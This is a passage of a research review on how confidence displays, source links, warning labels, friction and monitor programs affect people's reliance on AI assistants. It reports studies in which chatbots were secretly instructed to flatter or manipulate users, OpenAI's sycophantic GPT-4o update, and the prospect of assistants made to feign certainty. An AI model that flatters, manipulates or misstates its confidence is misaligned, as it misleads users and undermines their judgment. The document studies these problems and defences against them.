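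## Tests of confidence displays, sources and explanations

People who lack the skill or time to check every answer could check only the doubtful ones if they knew which those were. A calibration cue is anything in an assistant's interface meant to show them, such as a confidence score, a phrase like "I'm not sure" or a link to a source. Users are meant to rely on an answer more when the cue indicates higher confidence.

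A confidence display improves a user's decisions only if the confidence shown tends to be lower for wrong answers, she responds to it, and she has something better to fall back on. Suppose an assistant shows 55% confidence in its answer to a yes-or-no question, and that figure is accurate. Someone who knows nothing about the subject should still accept the answer, because the opposite answer has only a 45% chance of being right. The low score is useful to her if she can look the answer up or leave the question open.

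### Scoring a confidence display

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, then compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m ÷ N) × |average confidence in group m − share right in group m|

Here N is the total number of answers and n_m is the number in group m. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no groups:

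Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ_i (p_i − o_i)²

The stated confidence in answer i is p_i, and o_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better on both measures.

Suppose an assistant answers ten questions and gets seven right. Display A labels every answer 70% certain. Display B labels six answers 90% certain, and all six are right. It labels the other four 40% certain, and one of them is right.

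1. Display A has a single group, with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy, so its ECE is 0.
2. Display B's ECE is 0.6 × |0.9 − 1| + 0.4 × |0.4 − 0.25| = 0.12.
3. Display A's Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.21.
4. Display B's Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) ÷ 10 = 0.09.

Display A is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help users find the three errors, because it gives right and wrong answers the same score. Display B is less well calibrated but far more useful, since all three errors are among the four answers it marks as doubtful. Display B has the better Brier score, which measures both calibration and how well a display separates right answers from wrong ones.

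Another measure, the area under the curve (AUC), depends only on the separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Display A's AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance, and Display B's is 0.93.

### Confidence scores and joint decisions

People can respond sensibly to a good confidence score without making better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to guess from census records whether various Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. After each guess, participants chose whether to use an AI's prediction instead. Half of them saw a well-calibrated confidence score, given as how often the AI was right about similar people.

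Participants who saw the AI's confidence scores used its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, as the designers intended, but their final answers were no more accurate than those of the half who didn't see them. People struggled with the same cases as the AI, and on average they were less accurate than the AI even when it was least confident, so knowing when to doubt it didn't help them answer better. When the AI was very confident, they usually agreed with it already.

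Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time, people alone 82%, and people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence 89%. On the other two tasks, people with the AI also did better than either did alone. However, no group saw the AI's answers without its confidence, so the trial can't show how much showing the confidence contributed.

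Other groups also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review that supported the AI's answer. They did no better overall than people who saw only the confidence score. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people accepted more of its advice either way. On the book reviews, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on that task, which may have made them warier of its advice.

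Bansal's team also tried showing people the case for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. This made people less likely to agree with the AI in these cases, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. They still had to work out the right answer after rejecting the AI's.

### What people infer from an assistant's wording

Most assistants do not display a confidence score, so users have to judge an answer from its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. They had 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimate the probability that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers.

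| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o version | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had information about their likely errors that their ordinary explanations left out. Users were little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the multiple-choice questions they also overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made users more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

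Some participants saw answers that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an honest assistant by keeping only the cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But participants also had to choose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and those answers were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model, as in Zhang's experiment. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

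Small differences in phrasing can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In tests reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's".

### Doubt that carries no information

Expressions of doubt can help even when they are unrelated to whether an answer is right. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them using an AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. For some participants, half of the AI's answers included a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". These expressions appeared at random, so they gave no clue to which answers were wrong.

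| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without expressions of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but") | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Participants' accuracy rose by about nine points when the AI expressed doubt in the first person. The gain from impersonal doubt was smaller and could be due to chance. The AI was wrong half of the time, so anything that made participants more cautious about following it was likely to help. People without the AI did at least as well, probably because 93% of them said they had searched the web, compared with only 19% of those who saw the AI's answers with no doubt expressed.

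Random doubt would be less useful with a more accurate assistant. In the first-person group, an expression of doubt reduced participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right, and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. At those rates, adding doubt at random helps only if the assistant is less than about 74% accurate. That limit is rough, because on questions the AI got right, the group as a whole was no less accurate than the group that saw no expressions of doubt. But for doubt to help, an assistant that is right 95% of the time would need to express it mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

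### Tone, detail and strength of belief

These trials mostly recorded whether people accepted an answer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, November 2025) measured how far answers moved beliefs. The 304 participants rated factual claims and contested opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI's response, and could then change their ratings. The researchers varied how detailed the response was and how confident it sounded.

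Hedged responses moved beliefs an average of 10.6 points toward the AI's side. Emphatic responses, which used words such as "undoubtedly", moved them 13.2 points. Plain responses, the model's default, had neither hedges nor emphasis and moved them 15.6 points. People were also more likely to switch sides after plain responses than after hedged ones, but emphatic responses did not have this effect. Participants partly recognised the effect of tone, reporting less influence from the hedged responses.

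Responses with more facts, statistics and citations also changed beliefs more. Some of that difference may have been justified, because those responses contained more evidence. The tone, however, was unrelated to the quality of the evidence. Participants had no way of knowing this, and it is usually sensible to treat a hedge as a warning. But as a result, an assistant's habitual tone can change how strongly its users believe things.

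The AI was always right on the factual claims, so the study doesn't show whether tone or detail helps people catch errors. On the opinions, the researchers made the AI support participants' initial view half the time and oppose it the other half. Agreement with the AI rose from 50% to 65%, although the side it took was no evidence of which side was right. Participants misread which side the AI was on in about 10% of all trials.

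### Links to sources

A source link, unlike a confidence score, gives the user a way to check the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an AI that was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither. The last column below shows the sensitivity measure d′, calculated from these averages.

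| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 |

People accepted answers without explanations or sources more often when the answers were wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations mainly made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as a calibration cue should, but people still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

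One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37% of the time, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. Those who had links but did not open them answered correctly 24% of the time. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

Links also affected people who did not read them. Some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers for lacking links. A fake or irrelevant link could make an answer seem just as credible. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that AI search tools often produce statements that their sources do not support.

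Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Contradictions helped some people notice an error, but most overlooked them or did not act on them. With only three examples, part of the difference could also be due to the questions.

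### Trials from 2026

A score for a whole answer doesn't show which part is doubtful, so designers have tried showing uncertainty for smaller pieces. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people who answered medical questions with help from a small version of GPT-4o. Some saw a single score, some a score for each step of the reasoning, and some individual words shaded by how uncertain the model was when it produced them. A comparison group saw no scores.

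None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. One problem with shading is that a model can be uncertain which of two words to use even if both would be true. Uncertainty between "rose" and "increased", for example, might cast doubt on a well-established figure.

The scores for each step were meant to direct people's checking, but people who saw them checked less. They opened the links supplied with the answers on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the comparison group, and also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores let people judge the answers without outside help. Accuracy did not fall detectably, so the missing checks may have done little to improve accuracy on such hard questions. In earlier trials summarised in *PaperTrail*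 (2026), word-level cues reduced over-reliance but did not reliably help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

Adding explanations to confidence displays has not clearly helped. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain. Explaining the AI's uncertainty or its verdict made no detectable difference to their confidence or to how much they said they relied on the AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, though the effect depended on how good its explanations were.

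In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 49.8% of questions correctly after seeing its prediction and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence rose during the task. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as it had been before, they would have scored higher by accepting every prediction, so some of them relied on it too little.

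### How well models can identify their own errors

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that researchers can get well-calibrated confidence from language models, but that the models are worse at identifying which of their answers are wrong. On realistic factual questions, the AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper cites measurements from studies published in 2024 and 2025, so the newest models may do better.

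The paper gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time and withholds its least certain answers until only 5% of the rest are wrong. It would have to withhold more than half of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, it would answer fewer than 40, and most of the answers it withheld would have been right. The paper adds that most leading models rarely decline to answer, which keeps them useful but lets more errors through.

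A cue of this quality can still help a user decide what to check. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time, and its display flags 70% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones (an AUC of about 0.83). Out of 100 answers, it flags on average 3.5 wrong ones and 19 right ones.

If the user rejected every flagged answer, she would lose 19 right answers to avoid 3.5 errors. If she instead looked up the flagged answers in a reliable source, she could correct 3.5 of the five errors with fewer than 23 checks. Checking the same number of answers at random would find about one error. The benefit depends on her looking up the flagged answers, which most people in the 2025 trial by Kim and colleagues did not do.

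### Slanted and misleading assistants

Confidence scores and source links apply to the statements an assistant makes, so they can help a user notice a false one. The opinion writer might have looked up the 40% rise in trade if her assistant had marked the figure as doubtful. She would not have learned from a score about the towns where trade fell, because the assistant never mentioned them. If every suggestion had been true, an accurate display would have shown high confidence throughout, and every link would have led to a page supporting the claim.

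In the mathematical models, true statements, selectively chosen, can be enough to keep a user in error. To reveal such a slant, a cue would have to show how well an answer represents the available evidence, and none of these trials tested such a cue. A label that discloses a motive comes closer, but labelling books as sponsored did not clearly reduce the number of people who chose them.

An assistant can also mislead people about its confidence. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" strongly affect how much people rely on it, and a company could instruct its assistant to sound sure about one product and hesitant about its rivals. A company could also make its assistant hedge too little without meaning to, by training it on users' approval. In the 2024 trial by Kim and colleagues, people were less willing to use the AI in future if it had expressed doubt in the first person (2.91 against 3.25 out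 of 5).

Independent testers could expose some of this by asking questions with known answers. For example, they could measure how often an assistant is right about trade figures when it claims to be 90% sure.

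## Tests of warnings, added effort and outside checks

Besides confidence displays and source links, designers have tried giving users general warnings about an assistant's tendencies, making them think before they accept its advice, and checking it from outside the conversation.

### Disclaimers on AI writing

In late 2025, Röttger and colleagues tested whether a disclaimer would make writers more careful with AI text that misrepresented them. They asked 669 people in Britain to write paragraphs on political issues, then gave them AI versions to edit until the text reflected their opinions. About three-quarters of the writers had to acknowledge a pop-up disclaimer before editing, and again before choosing which version they preferred. Some of this group read that AI tends to make a writer's opinion seem more extreme and less open to change. Others read that it tends to make writing clearer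 and more relevant, and the rest read both.

Writers who saw no disclaimer edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own in 57.8% of cases. None of the disclaimers significantly changed either figure. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers accept AI text.

The distortion in this experiment was in readers' impressions of the writers, not in the writers' own beliefs. In the team's main study, readers rated AI-assisted paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, than paragraphs the same people had written alone. A writer would struggle to notice such a small difference in her own text, and the disclaimer described only a general tendency. Some writers may have checked their paragraph and correctly found nothing wrong with it. Showing writers how readers had misjudged them would better test whether they mind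 enough to act.

### Labels on a flattering chatbot

Legislators have proposed warning labels for chatbots, especially to protect minors. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested three labels on 2,610 people. Each person discussed a conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o that had hidden instructions to take their side. One group saw no label. For the others, a banner stayed above the chat throughout:

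- a basic label with the words "This chatbot is AI, not human";
- a sycophancy label, which warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong;
- a fuller label, which added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label had no detectable effect, perhaps because people already knew they were talking to an AI. The other two labels reduced people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they considered it and how inclined they felt to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. No label significantly changed how far people felt they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

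Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between how people see the AI and how much it influences them. Their figures are also consistent with a smaller gap. The fuller label lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and people's sense of being in the right by 0.09, which was not. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02. Before the experiment, the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth finding, so a worthwhile reduction is still possible. The evidence is stronger that the fuller label did not make people more willing to repair the conflict, because the confidence interval for that result rules out an improvement of more than 0.09.

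The labels did not reduce people's feeling that the chatbot understood and cared about them, and flattery may work through that feeling. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Chan and Sengupta in which flattery affected people even when they recognised it as insincere. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that a sycophantic AI caused in political discussions.

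Some warnings do reduce an assistant's influence. The warning about ChatGPT's party leaning made Americans harder to persuade, even though the chatbot had been instructed to be truthful. It gave people a reason to see the chatbot as an opponent, whereas a label about flattery describes a chatbot that takes their side. Information about an assistant's weaknesses can also lead people to reject good advice. In a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru, high school students who had read about ChatGPT's workings and limitations followed its wrong answers to maths puzzles about as often as other students did, but ignored its correct answers more often.

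### Thinking before accepting advice

Cognitive forcing is a type of friction that makes people reason about a decision while they are making it. Doctors use versions of it, such as checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, or a rule that they must first rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three designs with an AI adviser:

- people answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer;
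- people waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear;
- people saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI recommended a swap and explained it with figures on carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and so recommended removing the wrong ingredient. For comparison, some participants worked without AI, and others saw the AI's advice immediately, in some cases with a note when its confidence was low.

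| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow the AI when its advice about a meal was wrong, but they still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

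The top row shows almost no overall gain, which suggests that forcing also lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that when it was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its advice appeared immediately and about 67% with forcing. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this difference, and it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by five when the AI is right, so it would improve overall accuracy only with an AI that is right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, it would lower overall accuracy by nearly four points.

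People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simpler ones (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). Buçinca and colleagues report that people did best against wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted least. Their evidence is a correlation, which could also arise because trusting people follow advice more readily with any design. On average, people liked the forcing designs only slightly less (3.62 against 3.78), and that difference could be due to chance.

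The researchers also measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct swaps from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers, a rise that could be due to chance. On the easier step of choosing what to remove, the two groups gained almost equally (21 and 17 points). High scorers liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while low scorers showed no clear preference.

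Forcing has also failed in a professional task. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants predicted whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing did not reduce the bias that an AI's recommendations introduced.

### Friction in longer writing tasks

An assistant that writes a report may first show the user a plan of the steps it will take. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five such plans, each with a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before judging the work, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither.

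People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who considered alternatives. However, neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise, so the trial doesn't show that either exercise reduced over-reliance. The people who considered alternatives accepted faulty work most often, and doing both exercises brought no clear benefit. Users still rated the exercise about alternatives as more helpful, so their ratings were a poor guide to what worked, as they are with sycophantic assistants.

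Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, asked 398 people to write an essay on the four-day working week. One group had an ordinary chatbot. A second group had a chatbot that would discuss the topic from the start but offered to write text only after another AI model had found a position and a supporting argument in the participant's draft. The third group's chatbot began with the same restriction, but a timer lifted it after the time it had taken someone in the second group to unlock writing. A fourth group had no AI.

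Everyone then judged eight passages on the same subject without using AI. Half of them misreported the evidence or drew conclusions that didn't follow from it.

| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Unlocked by an argument | Unlocked by a timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |

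People who first had to make an argument wrote more of their essays themselves and asked the chatbot more questions than people using the ordinary chatbot. Of the 98 people who unlocked the writing mode, only 46 used it. The groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they judged the passages, with accuracy between 62% and 66% in every group.

Su and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, suggest that thinking about the topic early saved people time when they judged the passages. The results for people without AI fit this explanation poorly, since they wrote their whole essays unaided and still took longer to judge the passages. The timer group is also an imperfect comparison, because the researchers recruited it later and 34 of its 94 members finished without ever getting the writing mode. Still, the timer group copied about as little from the AI as those who had to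 make an argument, so restricting what the chatbot would do may have mattered more than whether a timer or an argument unlocked the writing mode.

The trial did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed. A writer who has to state her position before getting help would at least have a record of it, which people in the earlier experiments needed when they tried to recall their original views. The trial can't show whether such a record helps, because nobody in it was given a slanted assistant.

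Whether to delay help may depend on how much time people have. Su and colleagues describe research by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to a language model improved critical thinking under time pressure but could impair it when people had enough time.

### An alert from a separate program

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a program that displays a cartoon dog beside an AI chat to warn the user about manipulation. After each chatbot reply, a separate language model checks for five kinds of manipulation: flattery, favouritism toward a brand, claims to have human feelings or memories, unrequested topics slipped into an answer, and harmful suggestions. If it finds one, the dog barks, names the suspected kind and shows the user a question to think about.

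The 150 participants, in five groups of 30, planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to manipulate them in 10 of its 28 replies. In one, it praised a hotel that had worse ratings and a higher price than another nearby. After each of those 10 replies, participants chose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion.

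| Group | Followed the manipulative suggestions |
|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% |
| Briefing on manipulation beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Alert that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible alert made a statistically significant difference compared with no protection. Half of the unprotected group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of people given this alert. Because the groups were so small, the true fall in compliance could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 28 percentage points.

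The researchers had expected the required reply to give the most protection, as cognitive forcing would suggest. It gave no detectable protection, though it did not differ significantly from the dismissible alert. They suggest that writing a reply drew attention away from the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention.

### Is noticing needed for protection?

The dismissible alert changed people's behavior but not how much manipulation they reported. Participants could click a flag on any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. No version of the program significantly increased flagging. Afterwards, people with the dismissible alert rated the presence of manipulation no higher than the unprotected group did (3.12 against 3.51 out of 7).

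These measures can't show that the alert protected people without their being aware of the manipulation. The dog had just barked at the message and named the problem, so users had little reason to flag it themselves. Users were asked at the end how much manipulation was present, and with groups of 30, a modest difference could easily go undetected. The experiment does show that people can resist manipulation without discovering it themselves. If a separate program finds it, a brief prompt to reconsider may be enough.

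The reverse can also happen. People most often flagged the chatbot's claims to have human feelings or memories, but still followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them. Developers should therefore measure what users do as well as ask what they noticed. In this trial, a survey of awareness alone would not have shown the benefit.

But lower compliance is not always an improvement. A reply that flatters someone's good taste might still recommend a museum they would enjoy. The worse hotel was a bad choice by ordinary standards, but many of the other suggestions were not clearly wrong. The compliance figures also leave out the choices participants made after ordinary replies, so they can't show whether the alert made people better at telling good suggestions from bad ones or more reluctant to follow any.

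### Second sources and second models

*Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking new beliefs against outside sources when a chatbot may be distorting a person's beliefs. It also suggests less use at night, more contact with other people, and settings that make the chatbot challenge its user more. This is practical advice for clinicians, who have little data to go on, rather than the result of a trial.

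A second AI model is a quicker check than a human expert. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested this kind of check with simulated patients, some of whom described their symptoms in a biased way. The biased descriptions substantially lowered six language models' diagnostic accuracy. Changing the models' instructions helped little, but pairing the model that talked to the patient with a second one that reasoned about the case restored most of the lost accuracy. Because the patients were simulated, the experiment doesn't show whether real patients would accept the correction.

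As with Goldman's experts, a second model adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two assistants each get 95 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right. The table compares a pair whose errors are independent with a pair in which each assistant makes three of its five errors on the same questions as the other.

| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Three shared errors |
|---|---|---|
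| Both right | 90.25 | 93 |
| They disagree | 9.5 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 0.25 | 3 |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is right | 99.7% | 96.9% |

Comparing the answers exposes nearly all of the first assistant's five mistakes if the assistants' errors are independent, but only two if the errors are shared. Real models do share errors. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg reported in 2025 that when two models both got a question wrong on one public leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built the models.

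A separate monitor has the same weakness, and its mistakes can mislead people too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which a faulty fact-checking monitor led users away from accurate information. They argue that someone independent should audit both the monitor and the chatbot, because a program that can steer people away from manipulation could also steer them for its owner's benefit. Because the monitor has to read every message, they also recommend running it on the user's own device, which their prototype does not yet do.

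### Audits of slant and notices of change

An auditor can put hundreds of questions to an assistant and look for a pattern that no user would see in a single conversation. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did a similar audit in 2025, asking about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents from both parties perceived a left-wing slant in many of the answers, across nearly all the models. Someone who checked one assistant against another might therefore have found that they agreed, and missed the slant.

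Audits like this measure how an answer looks to readers. Most readers could consider an accurate answer slanted, or fail to notice that a balanced-looking one leaves out the strongest evidence. For the opinion writer, a better audit would compare the assistant's examples with a full list of towns that had closed their high streets. The audit by Westwood and colleagues also did not test whether people who know the results rely on an assistant more appropriately.

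An audit goes out of date when the company changes the model, and users may not know about the change. OpenAI did not announce the personality change in its sycophantic April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because it expected the effect to be subtle. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company promised to announce even subtle updates in future. Morrin and colleagues regard settings such as memory and conversational style as "dials" that affect how much weight people give to an assistant's statements, and want AI governance to address who controls them. A notice that these settings had changed would at least warn users that their past experience of the assistant may no longer apply. Neither OpenAI's promise nor the proposal by Morrin and colleagues includes a test of whether such notices change what users believe.

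### Developers' rules and the law

Companies also write rules for their own models. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency.

Giving a model a rule does not guarantee that it will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI later said it had not tested specifically for sycophancy before the release. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but other tests and early users' reactions looked good.

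In another experiment, with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the exaggeration. When they told the models not to make a writer's stance look more extreme, the exaggeration fell from 7.4 to 6.2 points, which could be chance. They then had the models write several versions of each paragraph, and used other models trained on readers' ratings to select the version closest to the writer's apparent stance. This cut the exaggeration to 3.4 points, but it also made paragraphs seem less clear and less confident. Writers preferred the AI text to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

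The European Union's AI Act addresses both manipulation and automation bias. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot with secret instructions to push people into a ruinous investment. It is less likely to cover a flattering assistant that nobody designed to manipulate, or a slanted article about a high street, where significant harm would be hard to prove.

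Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Their makers must enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias. This duty was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027. General-purpose writing assistants mostly fall outside the high-risk category. The duty also relies on awareness, and in the trials of labels and disclaimers, making people aware of an AI's faults did not reliably protect them.

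The Act separately requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. This notice is similar to the basic label that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, which had no detectable effect. The requirement may still help people who would otherwise think they were talking to a person.

### What the remedies cost

Friction takes time. Suppose someone asks an assistant 20 questions a day, it gets 19 right, and she waits 30 seconds for each answer, or ten minutes a day in total. If the wait makes her 16 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong answer, as forcing did in the experiment with meals, she avoids following one wrong answer about every six days, after about an hour of waiting. This doesn't count any right answers she rejects. An hour might be worth spending to avoid a dangerous mistake about medicines, but not to avoid a slightly worse restaurant.

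Su and colleagues found that friction need not lengthen the whole task, because people made up the extra minutes they spent writing by judging faster afterwards. People did report more effort (5.15 versus 4.47 out of 7), but they were not significantly more frustrated. However, they were being paid to finish. Someone at home can switch to an assistant without the friction, so a company that adds it risks losing users.

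People also get used to warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which repeated warnings lost their effect, though changing how they looked slowed the decline. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which people disregarded messages more often when the messages interrupted another task. The trial of their own program lasted under an hour, so it can't show whether users would still heed the dog after a month.

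False alarms could speed up this decline. In the group with the dismissible alert, the program flagged about 87% of the replies that the researchers had scripted as manipulative and about 23% of the others. Roughly a third of its alerts were therefore false by the script's standard. Manipulation was unusually common in the experiment. If only two replies in 100 were manipulative, about 22 of the program's 24 alerts would be false at the same error rates, and users would have good reason to ignore them.

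Buçinca and colleagues propose using the strongest forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve a decision. This would save time and might keep people from getting used to the forcing. But the approach would require a system that can predict when the AI is wrong and the user could do better, and they did not test one.
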